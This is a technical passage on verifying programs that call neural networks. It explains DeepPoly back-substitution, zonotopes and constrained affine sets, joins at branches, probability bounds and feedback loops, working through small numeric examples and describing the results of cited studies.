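DeepPoly finds a variable's range by back-substitution. It starts with the variable's constraint and repeatedly replaces each variable in it with that variable's own constraint, until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound, it replaces variables that have positive weights with their upper constraints and those that have negative weights with their lower constraints. For a lower bound, it does the reverse.

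The program's own statements can go through the same procedure. If the verifier treats d = y - x as one more layer, the upper bound on d comes out as follows:

1. Start with d = y - x.
2. Replace y: d = r₁ - 0.5r₂ - x.
3. Replace r₁ by its upper constraint and r₂, which has a negative weight, by its lower one: d ≤ 0.5v₁ + 0.5 - 0.5βv₂ - x.
4. Replace v₁ by x and v₂ by -x: d ≤ 0.5 - 0.5(1 - β)x.

The lower bound is d ≥ (α - 0.75)x - 0.25. The area rule sets both slopes to 0, so d lies between -0.75x - 0.25 and -0.5x + 0.5, which gives it the range [-1, 1].

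Singh and colleagues use this step to check a classifier. Their small example has two inputs in [-1, 1] and two outputs, and the task is to prove that output A always exceeds output B. The ranges are [1, 5.5] for A and [0, 2] for B, so subtracting them gives [-1, 5.5], which includes negative values and so doesn't prove the property. DeepPoly adds a variable for A - B after the last layer and substitutes backwards. One hidden unit feeds both outputs with weight 1, so it cancels in the first step, before the verifier has to relax it. The resulting range for A - B is [1, 4], which proves the property.

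Forward symbolic intervals with the same relaxations would not prove it. They would bound A and B separately, each with its own pair of functions of the inputs, so the shared unit's error would count twice. For this example they give [-1, 6] for A - B, which is worse than subtracting the ranges. The running example doesn't show this difference because d uses each hidden unit only once, so forward and backward bounds agree when the slopes are the same. The difference matters when a program uses an output twice or compares two outputs of one network.

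DeepPoly can also save time by stopping the substitution at an earlier layer and using the ranges stored there. If the substitution stops at the network boundary in a program, the bound on d = y - x uses the range of y, [-0.5, 1], and d is again in [-1.5, 2].

For probabilities, the verifier should omit the last step, which replaces the draws by numbers. Suppose the network reads x + 0.1n, where n is sensor noise, independent of x and uniform on [-1, 1]. The unit inputs now lie in [-1.1, 1.1], and back-substitution with both slopes at 1 gives d ≤ 0.55 + 0.1n. The range only shows that d is at most 0.65. The formula shows that d > 0.6 requires n > 0.5, which has probability 0.25. (The true probability is 0, since d never exceeds 0.55.)

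### Choosing the slopes

The area rule sets each unit's slope separately, without using any information about what the program does with the output, but the best slope depends on that information. For y alone, the upper bound is 1 + 0.5β and the lower bound is -0.5 - α, so slope 0 is best for both units and gives the exact range. For d, the upper bound is 1 - 0.5β and the lower bound is -0.25 - |α - 0.75|, so the best values are β = 1 and α = 0.75, which make the range of y much wider.

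| Slopes | Range of y | Range of d | P(d > 0.6) | P(d > 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both 0 (area rule) | [-0.5, 1] | [-1, 1] | 0 to 0.4 | 0.167 to 0.75 |
| Both 0.5 (parallel lines) | [-1, 1.25] | [-0.5, 0.75] | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 1 |
| Both 1 | [-1.5, 1.5] | [-0.5, 0.5] | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| α = 0.75, β = 1 | [-1.25, 1.5] | [-0.25, 0.5] | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| True values | [-0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | 0 | 0.25 |

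A verifier that tuned the slopes for the network's output and then passed the result to the program would choose the top row, which has the widest of the four ranges for d.

Even for d, no single setting is best for every question. The upper line 0.5 - 0.5(1 - β)x always passes through 0.5 at x = 0, and raising β flattens it, which lowers its left end and raises its right end. For the threshold 0.6, any β of at least 0.8 lowers the left end enough to prove that the probability is 0. For the threshold 0.25, the verifier needs the line to drop below 0.25 somewhere, and the line does so soonest with β = 0, at x = 0.5.

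Since every slope gives a sound bound, the verifier can try several slope settings and keep the best result for each event. Combining the rows of the table proves that P(d > 0.6) = 0 and that P(d > 0.25) is between 0.167 and 0.75. The second result is still loose, and better slopes can't tighten it, because the remaining error comes from the upper constraint on r₁ and from using a single line to cover both sides of the bend at x = 0. On either side alone, both units are stable, so the linear bounds are exact and there is no slope to choose.

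A trained network has too many unstable units for their slopes to be set by hand, but the final bound is a formula in the slopes, so an optimiser can adjust them by following the bound's gradient. The search may stop at a mediocre setting, which makes the bound looser, but the bound remains sound as long as every slope stays between 0 and 1. It is best to optimise the quantity relevant to the program's query, which may be an end of d's range or the probability that the linear upper bound exceeds the threshold.

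Another way to tighten the bounds is to narrow the input range [l, u] of each unit, since the relaxation depends on it. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* does this by estimating the values each unit can take, and reports certified perturbations up to 3.31 times as large as those of related work. However, the resulting bounds hold only with some probability, so they are not sound in the sense that Constantinides and colleagues require. In a probabilistic program, this probability is easy to confuse with the one being bounded. For example, a verifier might bound the chance of a crash over the program's random draws by 0.01, with a 1% chance that this bound is false.

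### One graph for the network and the program

The calculation for d works because the verifier has the network and the subtraction in one computation graph. In that graph, one arrow goes from x into the network and another goes from x straight to the subtraction. Back-substitution follows both arrows back to x and adds up the weights. In the upper bound, the path through the network contributes 0.5 + 0.5β and the direct path contributes -1, and adding them produces the cancellation. If the program gives the verifier a separate copy of x, the direct arrow is missing and the verifier can't cancel anything.

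Manginas and colleagues build such a graph for systems that combine networks with probabilistic rules. They compile the rules into an arithmetic circuit, a graph containing only additions, subtractions and multiplications. They attach the circuit to the networks' output layers and export everything in ONNX, a standard file format for networks. An existing verifier can then bound the final probability like any other network output. They use auto_LiRPA, which propagates bounds through general computation graphs.

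Joining the graphs also changes which methods apply. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes a method that computes lower and upper bounds on probabilities over a network's outputs and refines them iteratively. P(d > 0.6) becomes a probability of this kind once the subtraction is the network's last layer, because d is then an output rather than a program variable.

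A verifier can use the joined graph only if it supports every operation in the graph. Marabou did not support softmax or tensor indexing, so Manginas and colleagues could not run it on their full system and timed it on the digit-recognition network alone. Programs with branches or loops are also a problem because their graphs may differ from run to run.

### Products and smooth functions

Arithmetic circuits multiply uncertain quantities, so linear bounds need a rule for products. One follows from the fact that a product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. In the running example y lies in [-0.5, 1] and x in [-1, 1], so y + 0.5, 1 - y, x + 1 and 1 - x are all non-negative. Multiplying one factor containing y by one containing x and rearranging gives four constraints:

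- y·x ≥ -y - 0.5x - 0.5
- y·x ≥ y + x - 1
- y·x ≤ y - 0.5x + 0.5
- y·x ≤ x - y + 1

Back-substitution then proceeds as usual. With slope 0, y is at most 0.5x + 0.5, so the third constraint gives y·x ≤ 1, which is exact. The two lower constraints give -2 and -2.5 on their own, both looser than the -1 from plain intervals. But any weighted average of them is also a lower constraint. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give y·x ≥ -0.2y + 0.1x - 0.7, and substituting the same bound for y cancels the x terms and leaves -0.8, while the true minimum is 0. If the verifier knows the sign of x, the same kind of constraint gives 0 directly, because y and x then have the same known sign.

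DeepPoly has rules for smooth activation functions too. For the S-shaped function tanh on [-1, 1], Singh and colleagues draw a line through each end point of the graph, using the smaller of the two end slopes, which here is 0.42. This gives 0.42x - 0.34 ≤ tanh(x) ≤ 0.42x + 0.34. If a network returned y = tanh(x), back-substitution would put y - x in [-0.92, 0.92]. This is much tighter than the [-1.76, 1.76] that intervals give, but still much wider than the true range of [-0.24, 0.24], because the two lines fit the curve loosely.

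### The cost of each question

Forward symbolic intervals and zonotopes give every variable a formula that later statements can reuse. Back-substitution starts again for each new expression, because the signs of the weights decide which constraints apply. Singh and colleagues state that the work for one variable is proportional to n²·L, where n is the width of the widest layer and L is the number of layers.

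Bounding one expression takes roughly 13,000 multiplications for the ACAS Xu networks from the zonotope experiments, which have six hidden layers of 50 units. Computing the ranges of all hidden units takes about 4 million, compared with about 2 million for the zonotope analysis. The verifier computes these ranges once per input region, and answering another question about d then takes little extra computation.

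The computation grows with the number of bounds the program requires. The Racetrack controller picks the largest of nine outputs, so finding which actions are possible would require bounding 36 pairwise differences, each from below and above, or 72 passes. Optimising the slopes multiplies this number, because every trial setting requires its own pass. The verifier may also repeat all of these passes for each piece of the input space.

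The verifier doesn't need a separate pass for each linear program statement, because it can record a statement such as d = y - x as a constraint. It needs numerical ranges only at the event and where it has to relax something, such as a product or another network call. So a program that does ten linear steps after the network call and then tests one variable needs two passes, one for each end of that variable's range.

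### Digit sums and driving

The first version of the study by Manginas and colleagues gives the most direct measurements of how much precision single-graph verification loses by relaxing the arithmetic that follows the networks instead of solving it exactly. For n network outputs, an exact solution may have to examine 2ⁿ combinations of lowest and highest values. The first version called exact bounding NP^#P-hard. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), the published version, instead states that a decision version of the problem is NP^PP-complete. Under either classification, the problem combines a search over many candidates with a counting problem for each one.

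In the first experiment, a convolutional network reads several images of handwritten digits and the arithmetic circuit computes the probability of each possible sum. The network recognises single digits with 98% accuracy. The verifier must bound the probability of the correct sum when every pixel may change by up to ε. The end-to-end method passes intervals through the whole graph. The hybrid passes intervals through the network and then gives the circuit to Gurobi, an optimisation solver. Here are the average bounds and the share of samples certified as robust for ε = 0.001:

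| Digits | Hybrid: bounds | Hybrid: certified | End-to-end: bounds | End-to-end: certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.871 to 0.981 | 90.60% | 0.871 to 0.982 | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815 to 0.972 | 86.17% | 0.815 to 0.974 | 86.11% |
| 4 | 0.764 to 0.962 | 81.33% | 0.763 to 0.965 | 81.21% |
| 5 | 0.731 to 0.928 | 78.31% | 0.716 to 0.958 | 76.67% |

Exact arithmetic improved the results very little up to four digits. At five digits, the hybrid's interval was about a fifth narrower, and it certified 1.6 percentage points more samples. But its running time grew exponentially with the number of digits. With ε = 0.01, it verified no sample with five or six digits within 72 hours, although Gurobi could use up to 1,024 threads. The end-to-end method finished every configuration on a single thread. Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image just to check the digit-recognition network.

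For the second experiment, on the driving system, Manginas and colleagues selected 3,143 frames from dashcam videos in which the car obeyed the rules. They trained the networks on 80% of the frames and measured robustness on the rest, about 630. Each image has 230,400 input values. A frame counts as robust if the verifier proves that the probability of obeying the rules stays above 0.5.

| Largest change per pixel | Frames certified as robust |
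| --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% |

Each frame took about 0.09 seconds. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a perturbation of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The collapse between 0.0001 and 0.001 could mean that the networks are fragile to changes this small, or only that the intervals became too wide. The first version reports no search for images that actually break the rules, so its figures don't show which explanation is right. Loose bounds are the likelier cause, because interval widths grow quickly through six-layer networks without special training.

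Both methods used intervals inside the networks, so the study does not measure what relational bounds would gain. The hybrid's computation is exact only over the box of output ranges. In a frame with certainly no red light and no car in front, the circuit's formula reduces to the probability of accelerating plus the probability of braking, which the network's last layer always makes equal to 1. If braking lies in [0.6, 0.9] and accelerating in [0.1, 0.4], both methods put the sum in [0.7, 1.3]. The small differences in the digit table therefore show that exact arithmetic recovers little of the lost precision once the relation is gone.

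The single-graph construction does not require intervals. A verifier could instead run back-substitution through the same graph and trace the circuit's inputs back to the shared image. Manginas and colleagues name symbolic interval propagation as future work to get tighter bounds. It is hard to predict how much this would help their driving system. The circuit is small and the networks are large, so the relaxation errors of many unstable units could outweigh whatever cancels at the end, as happened with the zonotopes on large regions.

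## Handling branches and joins after the network call

So far, every run of the running example has executed the same statements. Many programs instead test a network's output and choose what to do next. Suppose the simulated vehicle has an accurate backup sensor, and the program switches to it whenever the network's estimate is more than 0.25 too high:

```
if y > x + 0.25:
    w = x        # reading from the backup sensor
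else:
    w = y        # the network's estimate
```

The guard is again d > 0.25, so it holds exactly when x < -0.5, with probability 0.25. The remaining error, w - x, is 0 if the guard holds. Otherwise it is d, which is at most 0.25 in that case. The true range of w - x is therefore [0, 0.25].

To prove this, a verifier has to bound the probability of each side of the branch and narrow its description of the state on each side. After the branch, it has to join the two descriptions into one that covers both.

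### Narrowing the range of x

With intervals, when the guard holds, x < y - 0.25 and y is at most 1, so x is below 0.75. When the guard fails, x is at least -0.75 because y is at least -0.5. These bounds also put the probability that the guard holds between 0.125 and 0.875.

The zonotope does worse. In terms of the noise symbols, the guard becomes -2e₁ + 2e₂ - e₃ > 1. To narrow the range of e₁, the verifier sets the other two symbols to the values that restrict e₁ least, e₂ = 1 and e₃ = -1, and gets e₁ < 1. This does not improve on the existing range of [-1, 1], and the same calculation does not narrow the ranges of e₂ and e₃ either.

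With both slopes at 0, the linear bounds give d ≤ 0.5 - 0.5x, so the guard can hold only if x < 0.5. They also give d ≥ -0.75x - 0.25, so the guard can fail only if x ≥ -2/3.

The verifier can then analyse the network again on the narrower range of x. This gives tighter bounds on y, which narrow x further. With linear bounds, the upper limit on x when the guard holds goes from 0.5 to 0.125 and then to -0.156. At that point both ReLUs are stable, so the fourth pass is exact and gives -0.5. Interval bounds also improve with each pass, but more slowly.

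| Method | x if the guard holds | x if it fails | Probability that it holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zonotope, symbol ranges only | [-1, 1) | [-1, 1] | 0 to 1 |
| Intervals, one pass | [-1, 0.75) | [-0.75, 1] | 0.125 to 0.875 |
| Intervals, four passes | [-1, 0) | [-0.531, 1] | 0.234 to 0.5 |
| Linear bounds, one pass | [-1, 0.5) | [-0.667, 1] | 0.167 to 0.75 |
| Linear bounds, four passes | [-1, -0.5) | [-0.510, 1] | 0.245 to 0.25 |
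| True values | [-1, -0.5) | [-0.5, 1] | 0.25 |

The linear bounds improve this quickly only if the slopes stay at 0. DeepPoly's area rule would change one slope to 1 in the second pass, and the limit would stay at 0.5.

Repeated narrowing works here because the program has a single draw. Suppose x were instead the average of 100 independent draws from [-1, 1]. Even if the verifier reduced the guard to x < -0.5, it could not narrow the range of any single draw, since the other 99 can always bring the average below -0.5. The guard limits only the sum of the draws, so the verifier has to store it as a constraint on that sum.

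### Keeping the guard as a constraint

*A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2010) does this with constrained affine sets, which combine the usual affine forms with a separate description of the values that the noise symbols can take together. At an inequality guard, the verifier leaves the affine forms unchanged and adds the guard to the description. If the description consists of linear constraints, the result is a constrained zonotope, the domain that had the narrower ranges in the quantization experiments.

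In the running example, the constraint -2e₁ + 2e₂ - e₃ > 1 means that d > 0.25. The affine form limits d to at most 0.75, so d lies in (0.25, 0.75] if the guard holds and in [-0.5, 0.25] if it fails. Intervals would give (0.25, 2] and [-1.5, 0.25].

A plain zonotope can't store this result exactly because the result is a triangle, and triangles lack the central symmetry that every zonotope has. Before the guard, the zonotope of pairs (x, y) is a parallelogram with corners (-1, -1), (-1, -0.25), (1, 1.25) and (1, 0.5). The guard keeps only the part above the line y = x + 0.25, which is the triangle with corners (-1, -0.75), (-1, -0.25) and (1, 1.25).

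There isn't even a best zonotope around the triangle. The verifier can complete the triangle to a parallelogram in three ways, by adding a copy rotated by 180 degrees along any of its sides. Any two of these parallelograms have only the triangle in common, so a zonotope around the triangle that fitted inside all three would have to be the triangle itself, which isn't a zonotope. Ghorbal and colleagues state that an intersection of zonotopes may have no best zonotope around it.

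The triangle reaches almost to x = 1, so the guard alone still doesn't narrow x. The affine form for relu(x) allows negative values and values below x, but the same constraint store can also hold two linear constraints on the symbols that rule these out. If the verifier adds these constraints for both units, the guard implies x < 0.5 and d in (0.25, 0.5], which is the exact range of d.

The extra precision requires more computation, because the verifier has to solve two linear programs for each variable, one for each end of its range, instead of adding up absolute weights. Storing only an interval for each symbol avoids the need for a solver, but it can lose all the information from the guard, as the running example shows.

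Ghorbal and colleagues give an example in which interval constraints on the symbols tighten the bounds in only one branch. The program draws x from [0, 10] and computes y = x² - x. If y ≥ 0, it sets y to x/10, and otherwise to x² + 2. Before the branch, the affine forms are x = 5 + 5e₁ and y = 32.5 + 45e₁ + 12.5e₂, where e₁ and e₂ lie in [-1, 1]. The condition y ≥ 0 doesn't narrow the range of either symbol. In the other branch, y < 0 gives e₁ ≤ -0.444, so x is at most 2.77, though its true value there is below 1.

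The analysis then computes x² on the second side, using a linear approximation centred on the middle of the narrowed range of e₁ instead of on 0. This puts y in [0.07, 9.72], whereas centring on 0 would have given about [-18, 30]. After the branch, the analysis finds y in [0, 9.72], while intervals, octagons, polyhedra and unconstrained zonotopes all give ranges at least as wide as [0, 102]. The true range is [0, 3].

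On five small test programs, the constrained domain usually gave the tightest bounds of the domains compared. For a piecewise cubic approximation of the cosine, it gave the exact range, [-1, 1], whereas polyhedra gave [-1.5, 1] and unconstrained zonotopes gave [-4.43, 4.71]. Polyhedra did better on a program that looks for the inputs at which a piecewise linear function equals 1. They gave [0.1, 0.4] and the constrained domain gave [0.1, 1], while the true answer was 0.1. However, the implementation used only interval constraints at guards, so the tests don't measure the effect of the linear constraints that help in the running example. None of the programs calls a network.

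### Joining the two sides

After the branch, w has the form e₁ on one side and 0.125 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ - 0.125e₃ on the other. If the program continues with a single state, the verifier needs one form that covers both. The join loses the guard's constraint because the two sides satisfy opposite conditions, which together allow every value.

Goubault and Putot give two ways to join perturbed affine sets, their name for affine forms with central and perturbation symbols:

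- The midpoint formula averages the two weights of each central symbol. Half of the difference between the weights goes to a new perturbation symbol.
- A faster operator takes the weight closer to zero, or zero if the signs differ. It then adds one new symbol per variable, just large enough to cover both sides.

A verifier could also describe w by a single new symbol, which keeps its range but removes its link to x. Or it could write w as x plus an error term, because the program's question concerns w - x. The error is 0 on one branch and in [-0.5, 0.25] on the other, so w = e₁ - 0.125 + 0.375h, where h is a new perturbation symbol.

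| Join | Range of w | Range of w - x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One new symbol | [-1, 1.25] | [-2, 2.25] |
| Midpoint formula | [-1.375, 1.5] | [-0.625, 0.75] |
| Faster operator | [-1, 1.25] | [-0.5, 0.75] |
| x plus an error term | [-1.5, 1.25] | [-0.5, 0.25] |
| True values | [-1, 1] | [0, 0.25] |

Only the last join lets the verifier prove that the error never exceeds 0.25. The faster operator gives d the same range it had before the branch, so the backup sensor does not improve the bound. But the error-term join gives w a wider range than the faster operator does.

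This trade-off has no general solution. An upper bound is a description that covers both sides under the stricter covering test for zonotopes. A least upper bound is one that every other upper bound covers, and perturbed affine sets generally don't have one. The verifier can then find at best a minimal upper bound, which it can't tighten without failing to cover one of the sides.

Several minimal upper bounds can exist for the same pair of branches. Goubault and Putot give an example with two variables, x and y. One minimal bound puts x in [-1, 5] and y - x in [-5, 1]. The other puts x in [-1, 4] and y - x in [-5, 2]. The first bound is better if the program later compares x and y, and the second is better if it uses x alone.

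The perturbation symbols need separate names, just as the relaxation symbols do. An earlier version of the domain, described in Goubault and Putot's *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis* (2008), gave each variable one anonymous union term. Subtraction added the sizes of these terms, so even w - w would not evaluate to 0.

### Guards and joins with one line on each side

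Singh and colleagues built DeepPoly to handle the operations of a neural network: weighted sums, ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling. A program analyser that uses the same kind of bounds needs its own rules for guards and joins, and the form of the constraints restricts those rules.

The guard y > x + 0.25 is a lower constraint on y, but y can have only one, and it already has y ≥ 0.25x - 0.25 from the network. The guard's bound is tighter only when x > -2/3. The verifier has to drop one of the two constraints, although it can keep the old numerical range of y. It also can't store the guard as a constraint on x, since constraints refer only to earlier variables and x comes before y, so it can only use the guard to narrow the numerical range of x.

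A join needs one lower line and one upper line that hold on both branches. For w, the upper line can be x + 0.25, because w equals x on one branch and the failed guard implies w ≤ x + 0.25 on the other. The lower line can be 0.5x - 0.5. Together they put w - x in [-1, 0.25], and the upper end is exact. With many draws, the lines become planes, and several choices may again be equally reasonable.

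### Writing the branch as part of the network

A ReLU is itself a branch. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation*, writes a small network as an ordinary program with one if-then-else for each unit. Some program branches can also be translated into network operations, and a verifier can then handle them with its existing rules for networks.

Suppose the program capped the error instead of switching sensors, by setting w = x + 0.25 when the guard holds. Then w - x is the smaller of d and 0.25, which equals d - ReLU(d - 0.25). The branch becomes one more ReLU unit in the graph, so the analysis doesn't have to choose a join. The upper bound still depends on the slope of the unit's lower line. With slope 1, the two copies of d cancel and the bound is exactly 0.25. The area rule would choose slope 0, which gives a bound of 1.

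The switch to the backup sensor can't be written this way, because w - x jumps from 0 to 0.25 at x = -0.5 and a ReLU network computes a continuous function. The verifier would have to add a variable that is 1 if the guard holds and 0 otherwise, and multiply by it. An exact solver can treat that variable as an integer, but a linear relaxation lets it take any value between 0 and 1, which loses most of the link between the choice and the value of d.

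### Following each path separately

A verifier can keep the two sides as separate states instead of joining them. The first state then has w - x = 0 and the second has w - x ≤ 0.25, so an error above 0.25 is impossible in both. However, the number of states can double at every undecided guard, so fifty undecided guards in a row can produce 2⁵⁰ paths, or about 10¹⁵.

Goubault and Putot suggest a compact compromise as future work. In their program f(x) - x, the perturbation symbol covers both paths. If it could take only the values -1 and 1, one for each path, the output would be represented exactly as the input plus or minus 1.

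*Towards Verification of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Radojicic, Grimm and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for hardware and control software, using affine arithmetic decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a graph that splits at each yes-or-no condition, here a discrete fault or an undecided guard, and holds an affine form at each leaf. The paper's example starts with b = 3 + e₁, then adds 10 if b > 3 and subtracts 10 otherwise. A single affine form for the result, 3 + e₁ + 10e₂, covers everything from -8 to 14. The diagram has two leaves, 13 + e₁ with e₁ > 0 and -7 + e₁ with e₁ ≤ 0, so it excludes the values between -7 and 13.

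Arithmetic combines diagrams leaf by leaf. When two diagrams contain the same condition, it combines "yes" leaves only with "yes" leaves and "no" leaves only with "no" leaves, so the result never mixes values from opposite sides of that condition. For each leaf, a linear program computes the range of the affine form under all the conditions on the path to it. If the running example tested y > x + 0.25 a second time, these ranges would decide the test on both paths, so the diagram would not grow.

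Radojicic and colleagues tested the method on a simulated water tank with a pump, uncertain flow rates and a possible sensor fault. A 40-second simulation, in which the controller ran every 0.1 seconds, ended with 387 leaves and took 6.8 seconds. A version with an injected fault and a process that detects it ended with 945 leaves and took 30 seconds. The diagrams stayed far smaller than the worst case, which is exponential in the number of discrete uncertainties, but they don't claim that the example shows how the method scales. A program that called a network at each step would also add hundreds of relaxation symbols to every linear program.

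The Boxes domain in the Racetrack study also keeps alternatives separate, but each piece is a box, so it doesn't record how y varies with x within that piece.

### Probabilities at guards and joins

The diagrams of Radojicic and colleagues handle ranges and discrete possibilities but not yet probabilities. A probabilistic verifier has to store each path's weight, which is the probability that a run takes that path. Guards along a path may depend on the same draw, so multiplying their probabilities can give the wrong weight, as with x and y. For example, the guards d > 0.25 and x < 0 hold together with probability 0.25, but multiplying gives 0.125.

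If the verifier can't decide the guard for every draw, each side's weight is a range. After one pass with linear bounds, the side with the backup sensor has a weight between 0.167 and 0.75, and the other side has a weight between 0.25 and 0.833. The upper limits add up to more than 1 because draws between -2/3 and 0.5 count towards both. When an event is possible on both sides, the verifier should therefore count each draw only once, as possibly inside the event if any side the draw might take allows the event.

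Narrowing the range of x also doesn't determine how x is distributed within that range. After the same pass, x lies in [-1, 0.5) if the guard holds. If the verifier treated x as uniform on that range, it would conclude that x > 0 in a third of the runs that use the backup sensor, but x is never positive in those runs. The sound method keeps the original distribution and bounds the joint probability that the guard holds and x is positive. Both can be true only if x lies between 0 and 0.5, so this probability is at most 0.25.

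At a join, the weights have to stay with their states. Suppose the program also records which side it took, by setting a variable `used` to 1 for the backup sensor and 0 otherwise. The event of interest is that `used` is 1 and w is positive, which never happens. After four passes with linear bounds, the verifier can reach three different answers depending on what it keeps:

| What the verifier keeps after the join | Upper bound on the event |
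| --- | --- |
| One merged state without weights | 1 |
| One merged state, and the probability that `used` is 1 | 0.25 |
| Two states, each with its own weight | 0 |

In the second row, the verifier keeps the probability that the program uses the backup sensor but no longer records which values of w go with it. It therefore has to allow every dependence between w and the use of the backup sensor, as it did with the marginals of x and y. In the third row, the state with `used` = 1 has w < -0.5, so the event is impossible.

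If the verifier keeps every weighted state, the number of states grows with the number of paths. It can instead merge states with similar descriptions, adding their weights, and keep states separate when they differ in a way the event depends on. Two Dempster-Shafer rows can be merged in the same way, into one row with the sum of their masses and an interval that covers both of their intervals.

Rounding also adds undecided mass. Near the boundary of a guard, a floating-point run may take a different branch than exact arithmetic would. Goubault and Putot (2013), in *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations*, point out that earlier error analyses assumed this never happens, so their bounds could be unsound. In their example, x is in [1, 3], and a program adds 2 to x if x ≤ 2 and leaves it unchanged otherwise. If the computed x is too high by u, the run takes the wrong branch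 for every x between 2 - u and 2, and the result is off by nearly 2. Their analysis intersects the branch conditions of the exact and computed runs to find the affected inputs and the size of the jump.

The verifier can compute the probability of the affected inputs. For example, it would be 0.1 if x were uniform on [1, 3] and u were 0.2. In the running example, if rounding changes the computed y - x by at most δ, only draws within 2δ of -0.5 can take the wrong branch, and their probability is 2δ. If δ is one in a million, adding this probability to the undecided mass barely changes the bounds, even though w can be off by 0.25 in the affected runs.

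## Handling loops that feed the output back into the state

Many simulations call the network at every step and use its output to compute the next input. Each step then starts from the bounds of the previous one, so a loss of precision in one step carries over into all later ones. Suppose the simulated vehicle steers back towards the centre of its lane by half of its estimated offset at every step:

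```
x = uniform(-1, 1)
repeat:
    x = x - 0.5 * f(x)
```

Here f is the network from the running example, which returns x for positive offsets and 0.5x for negative ones. A positive offset therefore halves at each step and a negative one shrinks by a quarter, so the vehicle always moves towards the centre.

| After step | True range of x | Intervals | Zonotope | Linear bounds, slopes 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
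| 1 | [-0.75, 0.5] | [-1.5, 1.25] | [-0.875, 0.75] | [-0.75, 0.5] |
| 2 | [-0.5625, 0.25] | [-2.125, 1.625] | [-0.757, 0.577] | [-0.5625, 0.25] |
| 3 | [-0.4219, 0.125] | [-2.9375, 2.1563] | [-0.650, 0.452] | [-0.4219, 0.125] |

The interval bounds diverge, widening by about 35% per step to a width of about 880 after 20 steps, when the true width is about 0.003. In the long run, the zonotope's range shrinks by a sixth per step, while the true range shrinks by a quarter.

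The linear bounds give the exact range at every step because they touch the true function at its extreme values. After the first step, for example, the upper line is 0.375x + 0.125, which gives the true value of 0.5 at x = 1. This exactness depends on the slopes. DeepPoly's area rule would set both slopes to 0 on [-1, 1], and the computed range would then stay at [-1, 1] at every step.

The slope test from the audit also works in this loop. The new x has slope 1 - 0.5·s₁ - 0.25·s₂ with respect to the old x, which lies in [0.25, 1] for all possible slopes s₁ and s₂ of the two units. Since the new x increases with the old x, evaluating the loop body at the two ends of the old range gives the exact range of the new x. Networks with many inputs rarely allow this shortcut.

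### The network as an adversary

The interval bound of 1.25 after the first step pairs an offset of 1 with an estimate of -0.5, as if the vehicle were at the right edge of its range and the network steered it further right. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) describes this as treating the controller as an adversary. The real controller corrects errors, but a verifier that stores only the controller's output range can't use that fact.

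Keeping x as an affine form doesn't help if each estimate gets a new noise symbol, since the ranges are then the same as with intervals.

### The wrapping effect

A program with several state variables can also lose the relation between those variables from one step to the next. No network is necessary for this. Take two variables, a and b, that start as independent draws from [-1, 1], and rotate the point (a, b) by 45 degrees at each step:

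```
a, b = 0.7071 * (a - b), 0.7071 * (a + b)
```

After one step, intervals give the exact range of each variable, [-1.414, 1.414]. But the new a and b both depend on the same two draws. In the second step the true a is the negative of the original b, so it lies in [-1, 1], while intervals give [-2, 2]. After eight steps the square has made a full turn, but the computed ranges are 16 times too wide.

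The bounds grow because the verifier puts a new upright box around the tilted square at every step and then rotates the whole box, including corners that no run can reach. This is called the wrapping effect. A zonotope avoids it here because rotation is linear and affine forms represent linear maps exactly.

The steering loop has no wrapping effect because it has only one state variable, so replacing x by a plain range after every step would not change the zonotope column in the table. In a program with several state variables, the verifier has to keep the relation between the network's input and output within a step, and the relations between the state variables across steps. A verifier that joins the network and the update in one graph but stores the result as a box loses only the relations between the state variables.

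Even with one variable, keeping the link to the initial draw helps bound probabilities. The event x > 0.1 after three steps has a true probability of 0.1. The exact range, [-0.4219, 0.125], overlaps the event but isn't inside it, so the range alone gives probability bounds of 0 and 1. Composing the linear bounds over the three steps gives x₃ ≤ 0.0429x₀ + 0.0821, where x₀ is the initial draw and x₃ is the value after three steps. The event therefore requires x₀ > 0.417, which lowers the upper bound on its probability to 0.29.

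### Taylor models

Researchers have studied these losses most in neural-network control systems. In such a system, a network repeatedly reads the state of a physical process, called the plant, and chooses an action. The usual task is to compute a set that contains every state the system can reach.

Early tools such as ReachNN fitted a polynomial to the whole network and sampled its inputs to bound the error. This kept the relation between input and output, but needed too many samples to be practical beyond a few dimensions. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) instead propagates Taylor models through the network layer by layer. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers the polynomial's error. An affine form is similar, except that its main part is linear.

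For an unstable ReLU, POLAR-Express uses a Bernstein polynomial, which is a weighted average of the function's values at evenly spaced points. Because a ReLU is convex, the polynomial p never falls below it, and the largest gap, p(0), is at the bend. The tool shifts the polynomial down by half the gap and uses the other half as the remainder:

ReLU(v) = p(v) - 0.5·p(0), give or take 0.5·p(0)

With a polynomial of degree 1, p is the line joining the end points of the graph, and the result is exactly the zonotope rule. On [-1, 1], degree 2 gives p(v) = (v + 1)²/4 and halves the gap from 0.5 to 0.25. In the steering loop, the new x is then

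-0.0625x² + 0.625x - 0.03125, give or take 0.09375

This puts it in [-0.8125, 0.625], compared with [-0.875, 0.75] from the zonotope. Raising the degree narrows the gap slowly, to 0.25 at degree 3 and 0.1875 at degree 4.

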